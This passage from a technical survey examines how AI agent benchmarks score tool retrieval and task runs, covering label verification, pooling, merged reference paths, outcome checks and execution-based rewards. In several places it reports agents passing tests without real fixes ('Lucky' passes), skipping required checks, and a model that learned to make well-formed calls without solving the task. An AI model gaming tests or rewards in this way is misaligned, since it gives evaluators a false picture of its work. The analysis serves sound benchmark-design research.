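The lead shrinks clearly only against the Qwen3 family. If training had mainly taught Tool-Embed-4B to prefer the labelled tool among equivalents, its lead should also have shrunk against the other five, but on average it shrank by only 0.4 points. This doesn't prove that the proposer caused the difference, because the Qwen3 models might really retrieve more equivalents than the others. But the 47% figure is hard to accept as it stands, and a fair test would take candidates from several unrelated retrievers.

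The same caution applies to another of the team's results, because Qwen3-Embedding-4B again ranked the tools. For 14.5% of the requests with a verified equivalent, the labelled tool fell outside the top ten while an equivalent appeared within it. These would otherwise be clear cases of withheld credit.

### How accurate is the verifier?

The team spot-checked labels by hand and wrote a protocol for reviewers, but does not report how many of the added labels are correct. It also did not run the tools to verify that they were equivalent.

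Even a low error rate could matter because the verifier checks so many candidates. It added about 3.2 tools per sub-request on average. If the labelled tool was among the 20 candidates, and GPT-4o-mini accepted every true equivalent and 5% of the rest, about 0.8 of those 3.2 additions, or one in four, would be wrong. Mistakes in the original labels can also spread, because the verifier treats the labelled tool as correct. If that tool covers only part of the request, as in some of the labels that Chakraborty and colleagues checked, its equivalents will also cover only part of it.

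Studies of document search give some idea of what error rates to expect. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, asked language models whether a set of retrieved documents contained the answer to a question. As a control, they substituted documents retrieved for other conversations. Of the two larger models, one accepted none of the 858 mismatched sets and the other accepted 4.1%. Four smaller models accepted 6.8% to 30.7%. These were easy cases, and near-equivalent tools should be harder to tell apart.

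Errors do less harm to a ranking when they are spread evenly over all systems. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 18,870 documents. The judges disagreed on 27% of them, but the two resulting rankings of 11 search systems still had a correlation of 0.89. However, *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) reports that language models and humans disagree in clusters, with judgments on ambiguous and policy-related queries among the least reliable. A retriever that tends to return the kind of tool the verifier wrongly accepts will gain more than the others.

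### Pooling the results of many systems

Researchers in document search met the problem of incomplete labels long before tool retrieval existed, and their usual remedy is pooling. For each query, they collect the top results of many search systems, merge the lists, and have people judge every document in the merged pool. If $R_i(q)$ is the list that system $i$ returns for query $q$, the pool is

$$P(q)=\bigcup_{i=1}^{N}R_i(q).$$

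No single system decides which documents the judges see, so the labels don't favour one proposer, as ToolEq's may. But documents outside the pool normally count as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for good documents the pool missed. This disadvantage for systems that didn't contribute to the pool is called pool bias.

Nelson and colleagues measured this effect on four document collections. Their 11 systems came from six families, five built on different embedding models and one on keyword search. For each family in turn, they treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant, as if the family had arrived after the judging.

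| Collection | Pairs of systems that swapped places | Largest loss in NDCG@10 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (research on COVID-19) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 0.008 |

The size of the bias therefore depends on how much the systems' results overlap. The team's solution is an LLM judge, which is cheap enough to assess the new documents each new system returns. This removed all 19 swaps. It took about 650,000 judgments, compared with 1.9 million if each system were judged separately, because the systems shared many results.

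Pooling is also useful because the labels it adds can lower a system's score. Recall is the share of known relevant documents that a system finds. If a system finds four of five and the judges then discover three more that it missed, its recall falls from 80% to 50%. NDCG can fall for the same reason. Under the best-over-references rule, added labels can never lower a score. A lower score isn't always appropriate for tools, though, because an agent that has one adequate booking tool doesn't need the other four.

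*Skill-Venus* (Dai, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used pooling to build a benchmark for skill search. Its queries come from logged runs in which agents searched for help with their current task. For each query, the team took the top 20 results of five retrievers from a library of 965,000 skills. One language model judged every candidate, and a stronger one reviewed only those marked as relevant, so the second review could remove wrong labels but not add ones the first model had missed. The benchmark has 1,000 queries and 3,785 relevant query-skill pairs.

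The team's own retriever was not one of the five, so any pool bias should lower its score. It still put a relevant skill first for 42.0% of queries, ahead of keyword search at 38.1% and the model it was trained from at 29.8%. It also led on 250 tasks that programs score by outcome, without using the pooled labels. All three agents scored higher with it than with any other retriever, although keyword search came within 1.2 to 2.5 points. The comparison between untrained models is less certain. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which was outside the pool, put a relevant skill first for 30.0% of queries, about the same as the 0.6B version, which was in the pool. The larger model may be no better at this task, or some of the relevant skills it found may not have been judged.

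Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *SkillRet*, audited their own skill benchmark by looking for duplicates among the skills, rather than for alternative skills for each request. They used a retriever from outside the model family they had trained to find each skill's five nearest neighbours, and had GPT-5.5 read both skills in full when a pair was similar enough. They then grouped the interchangeable skills, kept one from each group and redirected the labels to it. All 19 retrievers gained 2.7 to 3.9 points of NDCG@10, and their ranking did not change. Some of the gain may come from having fewer skills to search, since the audit cut the evaluation library from 6,660 skills to 6,006.

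This is what the score formula predicts when coverage is similar for every system. But the two audits disagree about how many labels were missing. When Kang and colleagues kept the substitutes as extra labels, only 6.7% of requests had one, whereas TooLEX found an average of 10.8 combinations per request on the earlier version. TooLEX searched a larger library and required a skill only to satisfy the sub-request, not to fully replace another skill. The gap is still very large, and nobody has determined how much of it comes from TooLEX being too lenient and how much from the SkillRet audit being too strict.

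### Better systems make the remaining errors harder to trust

A set of labels can also become less reliable as retrievers improve. Kochergin and Konovalov studied a shortcut for scoring systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. If none of the five retrieved documents is labeled relevant, the shortcut is to assume that they don't contain the answer. The two researchers tested it on 858 conversational questions with four retrievers of increasing strength.

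Of the sets without a labelled document, 28% still contained the answer with the weakest retriever and 72% with the strongest. The strongest retriever usually finds the labelled document when one exists, so its remaining apparent failures mostly occur when it found the answer somewhere else. A check with a separate model supports these judgments. For the three weaker retrievers, that model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly from the supposedly useless sets, but only 1% without any documents.

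The total number of wrongly failed sets fell from 173 to about 114 because the strongest retriever had far fewer apparent failures. Missing labels therefore don't necessarily lower a strong system's overall score more than a weak one's. But someone who reads the strong system's failures to see what to fix will mostly find answers that were fine. Similarly, a single reference run may detect agent failures tolerably well while most agents fail outright, but poorly once most of them succeed.

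### Similar tools that are not equivalent

Wider labels also carry the opposite risk of accepting a tool that looks equivalent but does the wrong thing. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of pairs of skills with the same general purpose, where only one skill in each pair meets the request. In one example, the user wants a program to return both a map and a table of distances. One skill returns both, while the other computes both but returns only the map.

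The team tested four public skill retrievers on requests taken from existing benchmarks. The conflicting skill appeared in the top three for 74% to 88% of these requests and came first for 25% to 29%. If an annotator had labelled the two skills as equivalent, the retrievers would have received full credit each time the conflicting skill came first. The team created many of the conflicts by altering parts of existing skills, so the figures don't measure how common such pairs are in real libraries.

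A good judge can often tell the two skills apart if it has the full text of both. On a sample of 96 pairs, two large models both chose the recorded skill for 88, whichever order the skills were presented in. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose correctly on only 298 of the 466 requests based on existing tasks. Truncating long skills can remove the passage where they differ, so it helps that TooLEX gives its verifier the complete documentation. But the verifier mainly checks whether a tool performs the same core operation as the labelled one. The two mapping skills arguably do, so it might still accept one in place of the other.

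Whether the two skills are equivalent depends on the request, since the skill that returns only a map is the right choice for a user who wants only a map. Labels should therefore record equivalence separately for each request, as TooLEX does. Merging two skills throughout a library, as Kang and colleagues did, is safe only if no request would need one and not the other.

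## Merging several successful runs into one reference

Benchmark makers who have logged several successful runs of the same task can combine the whole runs into one reference that accepts any of them. This also covers the order of the calls, which wider tool labels don't.

### A prefix tree for the room-booking task

The simplest combination is a prefix tree, which shares the common beginnings of the runs and branches where they differ. Suppose the room-booking benchmark has logged all three valid runs. A program builds the tree as follows:

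1. It creates a start node, where the agent has done nothing yet.
2. It inserts the Ana-first run as a chain of three nodes: read Ana's calendar, read Ben's calendar, book the room.
3. It inserts the Ben-first run. The first call already differs, so this run gets its own branch of three nodes.
4. It inserts the free/busy run, which also starts differently and gets a branch of two nodes.

The finished tree has nine nodes. To score a new run, the program begins at the start node and follows the branch that matches each call. The three valid runs each reach the end of a branch, while the blind run fails at its first call because no branch begins with a booking. A run that read Ana's calendar and then queried free/busy for Ben would follow the Ana-first branch for one call and then fail, even though it is also valid.

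A plain prefix tree accepts only the complete runs that went into it. It can accept other runs if the program also merges nodes that leave the agent in the same position. After reading both calendars in either order, or after the free/busy query, the agent has confirmed that both people are free. Merging those three nodes, and then the three bookings, leaves five nodes: start, Ana checked, Ben checked, both checked, and booked.

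So far the merged graph accepts the same three runs. If someone logs a fourth run, which queries free/busy, puts a provisional hold on the room and then confirms it, the merged graph also lets the hold follow the two calendar reads, so four logged runs yield six accepted paths. This recombination is the main benefit of merging, but it is also a risk because parts of valid runs don't always fit together, as with the login tokens from two different shops.

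### States that every success passes through

In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) merge runs to work out which steps matter. Their agents operate a computer through the screen, so each state is a screenshot. The method needs two to ten runs already known to be correct.

The program first decides which screenshots show the same state. It uses measures of visual similarity for the clear cases and a language model to compare the doubtful pairs side by side. The model ignores differences in window decoration or timestamps but treats differences in data or controls as meaningful. The program then merges equivalent states into a graph and looks for dominators. A state $d$ dominates a state $s$ if every path from the start to $s$ goes through $d$. The states that dominate a successful ending count as essential, and the rest are optional. In the team's example,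 an agent opens the editor VS Code and searches for text. A loading screen appears in only some of the successful runs, so it is optional, while the editor's main window is essential.

A new run normally passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state. Extra states never count against it, so if the essential states are A, B, C and D, the run A, X, B, Y, Z, C, D passes. This rule allows harmless detours, but it would also pass an agent that deleted a file along the way, as long as the last screen looked right.

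Which states count as essential depends heavily on the equivalence rule. In the five-node room-booking graph, every path goes through "both checked", so the blind run fails, as it should. But the screen just before the booking shows Ben's calendar, Ana's calendar or a free/busy result, depending on the run. The method would probably treat these as different states because they display different data. The three runs would then share only the start and the finished booking, and the blind run would pass with full marks.

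Tool names have the same problem. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) runs several agents on each task and calls a tool critical if it appears in every successful run. For the three valid room-booking runs, only the booking tool is critical.

With too few runs, the opposite error is more likely. Suppose a loading screen appears in 80% of successful runs. The chance that three training runs all contain it is $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$. If they do, the method treats the screen as essential and fails the one in five valid runs that lack it. With ten training runs, the chance drops to 11%.

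Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 28 runs involving a custom VS Code extension. Three correct runs formed the reference. Of the other 25, 11 were correct, 11 failed because the extension was missing, and three failed because of the agent's own mistakes. The method classified all 25 correctly. It was worse at identifying why a run had failed, recognizing eight of the 11 missing-extension failures and one of the three agent errors. They put the accuracy of the agent's own reports of success at 82.2%, although no whole number of runs out of 25 gives that figure.

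The team describes this as a preliminary, synthetic test, and its sample is too small to show that valid alternatives won't be wrongly failed. A method that wrongly failed 24% of valid runs would accept all 11 by luck about one time in 20. The test also covered only one scenario, so it provides little evidence about agents that work differently.

*DetourBench* can establish necessity more directly because it computes all the routes through its tasks. It deleted the nodes on each task's shortest route one at a time, searching again after each deletion. Across 25 tasks, 309 of the 314 deletions made the goal unreachable, and the other five nodes had substitutes. The tasks have explicit built-in prerequisites, which made the search possible and explain why so many nodes were necessary.

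### Graphs from demonstrations and graphs written by hand

For 119 phone tasks, *ElderBench* merges several human demonstrations of each task into a task graph. Most of these tasks are awkward to run live because they involve payments or private accounts. A program matches screens by their text, layout and components, and each recorded action becomes an arrow from one screen to the next. An agent succeeds if its actions follow the arrows to the end and it then declares the task finished. A tap may miss the recorded point by up to 50 pixels, and typed text needs only an approximate match.

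Even so, the best agent completed only 31.1% of these tasks, while the best on the 130 live tasks completed 76.2%. The paper suggests that the graphs may be partly responsible, since every action must match a recorded arrow, whereas a live agent can recover by another route. The agents' ranking also changed. Qwen3-VL-Plus beat UI-Venus-1.5 76% to 51% on the live tasks but lost 16% to 31% on the graphs. The two sets use different tasks and apps, so these scores can't show how much of the reversal comes from missing arrows.

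Another option is to write the graph by hand. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) describes each task with a finite automaton, a graph in which the current state and the next call determine the following state. A person verifies the automaton for each request. The paper covers about ten tasks in each of 14 small simulated worlds, such as a farm robot and a smart home.

Before comparing a run with the accepted paths, the program removes reads and other calls that leave the state unchanged. It then counts the edits, $\text{LD}$, needed to turn the run $x$ into an accepted path $y$, and takes the best score over all accepted paths:

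$$\text{PC}(x)=\max_y\left[1-\frac{2\,\text{LD}(x,y)}{|x|+|y|+\text{LD}(x,y)}\right].$$

For the room-booking task, the automaton would have to treat a completed availability check as a change of state, even though reading a calendar changes nothing in the office. Otherwise the program would remove the step that distinguishes a valid run from the blind run. The runs score as follows when the checks are kept.

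| Run | Only the Ana-first path accepted | All three valid paths accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-first | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Free/busy | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Blind | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Adding the other two paths gives the valid runs full marks. It also raises the score of the blind run, because that run differs from the short free/busy path by only one call. But with a pass mark of 1, every valid run now passes and the blind run fails.

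Michelakis and colleagues found errors that an outcome check missed. In one task, the agent had to check whether a rule appeared in the terms of service before enforcing it, but it enforced the rule without checking and still reached the expected final state. Across the legal-compliance world, every end state was correct, but path scores averaged 0.41.

However, a low path score can come from a gap in the automaton rather than bad behaviour. The program counts any call that the automaton doesn't allow in the current state as harmful, so it treats a safe call that the automaton's writers forgot the same as a dangerous one. The team also tried adding references made by deleting or replacing the harmful calls in the agent's own run. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.46 to 0.65, the largest gain of any model, although the model averaged 4.1 harmful calls per task. With these references, a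 run scores higher if it is easy to repair, so the gain doesn't show that the references cover more valid solutions.

*CORE* also has an efficiency score, which compares a run with the longest accepted path that is no longer than the run. The Ana-first run makes three calls and would therefore still get full marks for efficiency, although the free/busy run needs only two.

### A merged reference for coding agents

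*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of merged references. It adapts the method of Sharma and colleagues to coding agents. The team collected 2,614 runs on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair reported problems in real software projects and tests check the repairs. Eight models produced the runs, all using the same harness, OpenHands.

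A task needed at least five passing runs to get a reference, and 47 tasks qualified. The final set contains 1,815 runs from these tasks, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed. As with single references, this selection made the benchmark easier, raising the pass rate from 53% to 63%. The five-run rule accounts for at most 52 of the 253 missing passes, because each task it removes has at most four passing runs.

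To merge two runs, the program has to recognise actions that do the same thing. It tries four tests in order and stops at the first match:

1. The two actions have exactly the same content.
2. They concern the same function, class or module in a file.
3. They read or edit ranges of lines in the same file that overlap by at least 30%.
4. They are terminal commands of the same kind, such as two search tools, and share more than half of their words.

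Varying the overlap cut-off from 10% to 50%, or the word-similarity cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, did not change the ranking of the models.

Each action also gets a label for its purpose: exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what the agent has already done, so reading a file is exploration at first but verification after the agent has edited that file. Seven annotators, five of them human, reached a consensus on 192 of 200 sample actions, and the automatic labels matched the consensus on 93.8% of these.

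The program compares each run with a reference that excludes the run itself, and calculates two different scores. One is designed to separate passing from failing runs. With every part on a scale from 0 to 100, it is

$$f = 0.20A + 0.15C + 0.30H + 0.35T.$$

$A$ measures how well the run's actions and their order match the reference, and $C$ is the share of the reference's states that the run visits. $H$, for coherence, rewards moving forward from exploring to editing to testing and penalizes going back or retrying blindly. $T$ compares the mix of purposes in the early, middle and late parts of the run with the mix in the reference. The team chose the weights on a separate set of 278 runs.

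The other score rates the quality of the process:

$$q = 0.25P + 0.25H + 0.18S + 0.12W + 0.10A + 0.10O.$$

Here $P$ is the share of the best-matching path that the run covers, $S$ is the share of the reference's stages that it matches, $W$ is the similarity between the two sequences of stages, and $O$ is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A passing run is Ideal with a score of 70 or above, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47.

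$q$ can't fully separate a poor process from an unfamiliar one, because much of it depends on resemblance to the reference. A valid run that matched none of the reference's actions would lose the points for $P$ and $A$, so it could score at most 65 and never be Ideal. Coherence is also biased, because it counts returning to reading the code after a failed test as going backwards, though good programmers do the same.

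### Lucky passes and unfamiliar solutions

Of the 1,136 passing runs, the program rated 229 as Ideal, 785 as Solid and 122 (10.7%) as Lucky. It sorted the Lucky runs into five groups using fixed rules, without human labels.

| Group | Runs | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated attempts until one works |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix that the tests accept |
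| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A quick fix with no testing |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | A legitimate approach missing from the reference |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Long, unfocused searching |

Even five merged runs miss valid solutions, as the 15 divergent runs show. In one of them, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a fault in the documentation tool Sphinx, changed the order in which some filters ran, and tested the repair. The run covered only 11.3% of the reference and scored 37. Without these 15 runs, the Lucky rate falls to 9.4%.

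Fifteen is probably an undercount. The program puts a run in this group only after ruling out the other four groups, and it detects incomplete implementations partly by comparing the run's edits with those in the reference. Some of the 41 runs labelled as partial fixes may therefore be complete fixes made elsewhere in the code. A run in this group did not necessarily follow good practice, though, since two of the 15 contained no verification.

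About 53% of the passing runs were coherent and well ordered but had low structural overlap with the reference, so the path comparison alone would have made them look weak. This suggests how varied successful runs are.

Some Lucky runs passed even though their logs show no repair. On a task from the Requests library, the log of a GPT-5.3-Codex run shows a script to reproduce the fault but no edit to the library's source, and the log of a GPT-4.1 run shows no edits at all. Either the logs omitted the edits or the tests could pass without a repair, and in both cases the runs would make bad references.

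The proportion of passing runs classed as Lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Ranking the models by the quality of their passing runs also gave a different order from ranking them by pass rate. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate, 34.9%, but came third for quality, and it stayed third on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved. Its quality rank reflects how it works when it succeeds and gives users little indication of how often it will succeed.

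### Which runs go into the reference

A reference that excludes the run being scored can still include other runs from the same model, which gives that model an advantage. To measure it, Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt every reference without any runs from the model under test.

| Model | Quality, its other runs allowed | Quality, its runs excluded | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.5 | 63.7 | 1 → 2 |
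| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 63.7 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0 | 65.5 | 3 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7 | 59.4 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 60.4 | 58.1 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.0 | 56.3 | 6 → 6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.1 | 55.6 | 7 → 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 8 → 8 |

Seven of the eight scores fell, and the mean change was 1.99 points. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86. Only the top three models changed places, and their original scores were within half a point of one another. Including a model's own runs in the reference evidently raises its score a little, but it doesn't decide the ranking here.

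This tests dependence on a single model well, but it is weaker at detecting dependence on a family of models. Three Claude models produced 51% of the passing runs, so a reference that excludes one of them will often still contain runs from the other two. Every run also came from the same harness, so an agent with different tools might lose far more than two points.

The team also varied the number of merged runs on the 278-run pilot set. It judged the references by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

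| Runs merged | AUROC | Samples the program could score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.749 | 41 of 41 |
| 3 | 0.697 | 40 of 41 |
| 4 | 0.670 | 36 of 41 |
| 5 | 0.777 | 31 of 41 |
| 6 | 0.863 | 13 of 41 |
| 7 | 0.822 | 10 of 41 |

The results vary too much between samples to establish the best number of runs to merge. Six runs scored highest, but large references exceeded the program's limits on complicated tasks, so the figures for six and seven come mainly from easier cases. The team recognises this survivorship bias and settles on five. The same bias could explain why five did better than two, since a quarter of the samples had dropped out by five. AUROC fell from two to four runs, where most samples remained.

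On one task, the choice of runs to merge mattered more than the order in which the team merged them. The team tried ten combinations of four runs, each in six orders. The choice of runs accounted for 64.1% of the variance in AUROC and the order for 35.9%. Average AUROC ranged from 0.667 to 1 across the combinations. The choice probably matters at least as much when there is only one reference run.

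Keeping the runs separate worked slightly better for telling passes from failures. When the team compared each run with every available passing run and kept the best match, AUROC was 0.805, against 0.766 for the merged reference. One likely reason is that $C$ counts the states on all branches, so each added route lowers the score of an agent that follows a different one. In the unmerged room-booking tree, even the Ana-first run visits only three of the eight nodes after the start. The merged reference for one Matplotlib task had 359 states, of which a nine-step solution could cover at most 2.5%.

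The merged graph is more useful for diagnosis. On a task from the astronomy library Astropy, it showed that successful runs split into two approaches at the eighth state and that another run departed from both approaches by editing a third file. A best-match score wouldn't show this. A benchmark that only needs a pass/fail result has less reason to merge runs.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a task has four valid paths and a particular agent's successful runs take them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If the benchmark has logged $n$ independent successes from this agent, the next success takes a path that is not in the log with probability

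$$U(n)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

For each path, the formula multiplies the chance that the next run takes it by the chance that all $n$ earlier runs missed it. The result is 63.5% with one logged run and 17.1% with five, so the agent's expected coverage rises from 36.5% to 82.9%. The remaining gap closes slowly because the rare paths appear last.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only the number of paths that appear exactly once in the log, $N_1$:

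$$\hat U = \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If five runs take one path three times and two other paths once each, the estimate is $2/5=40\%$. Paths seen only once were nearly missed, so having many of them suggests that others probably were missed. On average the estimate equals $U(n-1)$, which is close to $U(n)$ when the log is large.

The estimate is crude with only a handful of runs. A single run always gives an estimate of 100%. If five runs take the most common path three times and the second path twice, the estimate is zero, even though the two missing paths together account for 20% of successes. The estimate also depends on the equivalence rule, because small variations count as new paths under a strict rule.

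Both formulas fail for a different agent. If the new agent takes the paths with probabilities $q_i$, the chance that it takes an unseen one is

$$\sum_i q_i(1-p_i)^n,$$

and the log contains no information about $q_i$. Consider an agent that has the same four paths but the opposite preferences, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Logged runs | Unseen path, same agent | Unseen path, agent with opposite preferences |
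|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 54.7% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 36.3% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 19.1% |

A reference merged from 20 of the first agent's logged runs still scores the second agent less accurately than one merged from five runs scores the first. If the second agent uses a path that the first never takes, adding more of the first agent's runs doesn't help. Runs from several unrelated agents are more useful, for the same reason that document retrieval researchers pool results from different search systems.

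Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, give a guarantee for seeing every transition from one action to the next. If there are $r$ transitions and each occurs in a run with probability at least $p_{\min}$, then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs are enough to see all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. For one set of coding runs, with 51 transitions and a minimum probability of about 1%, this gives 693 runs for 95% confidence. The same argument applied to the four paths above gives 88, though 59 would do, because the bound is cautious. Either number is far above the five runs behind each reference in *AGENTLENS*, and it again holds only for agents that behave like those in the log.

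### What successful runs alone can't teach

No number of successful runs can show that an unseen run is invalid. E. Mark Gold proved a general version of this limit in 1967. In Gold's setting, a language is a set of sequences, and a learner sees examples from it one at a time and guesses the language after each. The valid set $V(t)$ is such a language, with runs as its sequences. Gold showed that if the possible languages include all the finite ones and at least one infinite one, no learner can work out every one of them from positive examples alone.

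Suppose the learner is given valid runs that query free/busy one, two or three times and then book the room. The true rule may allow any number of queries, or at most three. If the learner infers that any number is allowed and the limit is really three, no valid run will ever contradict it. If it later switches to a limit of three, a valid run with four queries may appear, and then the same problem arises at four. The learner isn't guaranteed to settle on the right rule in both cases.

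Real tasks usually have a maximum number of steps, so the set of valid solutions may well be finite. A learner that stores every successful run will then eventually have them all. But it can never determine when the set is complete, and until then it can't distinguish a valid solution it hasn't stored from a wrong one.

Cho and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to model the observed runs. They start from a prefix tree and merge all nodes reached by the same action. Unlike the prefix tree, which accepts only the observed runs, the merged automaton also accepts other combinations of their transitions. In the room-booking task, one run books the room right after reading Ben's calendar and another right after reading Ana's, so the merged automaton would accept a run that reads Ana's calendar and books the room without checking Ben's.

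On twelve datasets, the automata had only 7 to 43 states and could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs, on average. They rejected almost all runs whose steps the team had shuffled. They were worst at detecting a missing step, and on one τ²-Bench domain they accepted 39% of the runs from which the team had deleted one action. This is a serious weakness for a benchmark, because a skipped check is often what makes a run invalid.

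Whether a run fitted the automaton also predicted its success no better than chance. This is unsurprising because the team built the automaton from both failed and successful runs, so it describes what agents do rather than what they should do. More detailed features, such as how unusual a run's transitions were, predicted failure much better, with an AUROC of up to 0.94.

One automaton, built from the τ²-Bench runs of four models, could replay all four models' runs completely. The team concludes that the harness and tasks shape the sequence of actions more than the model does. This is encouraging for references that must serve several models in one harness. But the automaton checks one transition at a time, so it can accept whole paths that appear in no logged run. Replaying every run therefore doesn't show that the models' complete solutions are the same.

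### More valid paths and more bad habits

Each added run may contribute a valid path that the reference lacked, but it may also contribute a mistake. If 10.7% of passing runs have a weak process and these runs are spread evenly over tasks, a reference made from five random passes contains at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-0.107)^5 \approx 43\%.$$

With ten runs, the figure is 68%. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, 30 of the 47 tasks had at least one Lucky run that could enter the reference. When the team removed all the Lucky runs and rebuilt the references, the Lucky rate rose from 8.3% to 9.2%, and the ranking of models stayed the same. The rate starts below 10.7% because this test used newly built references. The bad habits in the Lucky runs had made the references slightly more permissive.

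A wrongly accepted run can have a much larger effect on methods that look for essential states. If a faulty checker lets the blind run into the room-booking reference, checking availability no longer appears in every accepted run, so the method drops a real requirement. Suppose one in 50 accepted runs skips that check. Going from three runs to ten raises the chance of losing the requirement from 6% to 18%, but lowers the chance of keeping an unnecessary loading screen from 51% to 11%.

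Adding runs therefore helps most when the success check is reliable and the new runs come from agents that work differently. If the check is weak, improving it first makes more sense, because each added run could bring a mistake into the reference. A written requirement to check both people's availability would also exclude the blind run, whatever the merged reference contains.

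## Scoring results instead of paths

If the final answer and the final records are enough to tell whether an agent has done its task, a benchmark can use an outcome check instead of a reference path. An outcome check accepts any route to the right result. In the room-booking task, it would check for a booking of the right room on Tuesday at 10, so the Ana-first, Ben-first and free/busy runs would all pass.

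If an outcome check accepts every proper result, it raises the coverage $c$ in the score formula $m = sc + (1-s)f$ to 1 for every agent. Agent A, which solves 80% of tasks, and agent B, which solves 65%, then score 80% and 65% if no invalid run passes, so the better agent ranks first again. But ignoring the path can also raise $f$, the share of invalid runs that pass. If none of A's invalid runs pass and half of B's do, B scores $0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.5 = 0.825$, which is higher than A's score. An outcome check therefore ranks agents fairly only if it rejects most invalid runs.

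### Checking the records

ThinkingBox, the system behind the quiet-room example, scores agents mainly by the state of the records after a run. Microsoft says this requires the agent to start from known records, change them only through the tools provided, be able to ask a simulated user for missing details, and get a fresh copy of the environment for every attempt. Under these conditions, any change in the records must come from that run.

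The quiet-room task starts with a hotel booking that has no special requests and an open support ticket. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking, close the ticket with the correct resolution, and tell the customer that the hotel can't guarantee the room. No field in the records holds whether the agent said this, so an LLM judge answers one yes-or-no question about the agent's reply.

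Microsoft contrasts this with a test that requires four calls in a fixed order: get the booking, get the customer's profile, modify the booking and update the ticket. An agent that reads the ticket first, skips the profile or repeats a read after a temporary error can still finish the job, but it would fail the test. ThinkingBox inspects the calls only when a task requires or forbids a particular action. Microsoft gives reasons for this design but reports no experiment comparing it with path match.

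A state check still needs a rule for which end states count as equivalent. One of Microsoft's sample tests computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole database, and compares it with the expected hash. This catches side effects such as a change to another customer's booking, but it also fails a run for any harmless difference in the stored data. Another sample test inspects only the booking and the ticket, so it would miss that change. It also looks for one exact wording of the request. If the booking tool accepts free text, an agent that writes "not near the elevators or ice machines" has done the job and still fails. Test writers must anticipate variants here too, although this is much easier for one field than for a whole path.

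Once the expected records exist, they can be used to score any number of attempts. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 65.36% of its runs. It passed all 20 on 128 tasks and none on 45. The logs were still useful for diagnosing failures, because some errors can't be seen in the final records alone. On average, 77.5% of a model's failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful look-up that the agent didn't recover from.

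### Rewards from execution

Researchers have tested the choice between scoring paths and scoring results more directly in training, where they can train the same model with different rewards and compare the outcomes. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that doesn't use a reference path. Its four components add up to 10 points, which are then scaled to a range from 0 to 1.

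| Component | Points | How a run earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 or 1 | The program can parse the whole sequence of calls |
| Schema | 0 to 3 | One point each for valid tool names, correct parameters and correct data types |
| Execution | 0 or 1 | Every call runs without an error |
| Answer | 0 or 5 | The final output is the expected answer |

The scoring deducts a quarter of a point for each mismatched parameter or data type, and all three schema points for one invalid tool name. The answer has such a large weight because, when the weight was smaller, the model learned to make well-formed calls without solving the task.

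The team calls the reward trajectory-invariant, meaning it depends only on properties a program can verify from the run and its environment, not on similarity to a reference. They conclude that every valid solution gets the maximum. But under their own rules, an agent that hits an error, retries and reaches the right answer loses the execution point and gets 9 out of 10. An invalid run can also get the maximum. If the expected answer is "The room is booked for Tuesday at 10", the blind run earns all 10 points.

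To test the reward, Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and measured its accuracy on 766 tasks with tools not seen in training. One version rewarded only the format and the answer. Another used ToolRL, an earlier method that rewards matches with a reference path. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, grouped by the number of tool calls a task needs.

| Calls needed | Format and answer only | ToolRL (reference path) | TIER without execution | Full TIER |
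|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.38 | 90.00 | 95.21 | 99.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 14.74 | 14.74 | 97.89 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 17.33 | 20.00 | 100.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 24.44 | 22.22 | 93.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.00 |

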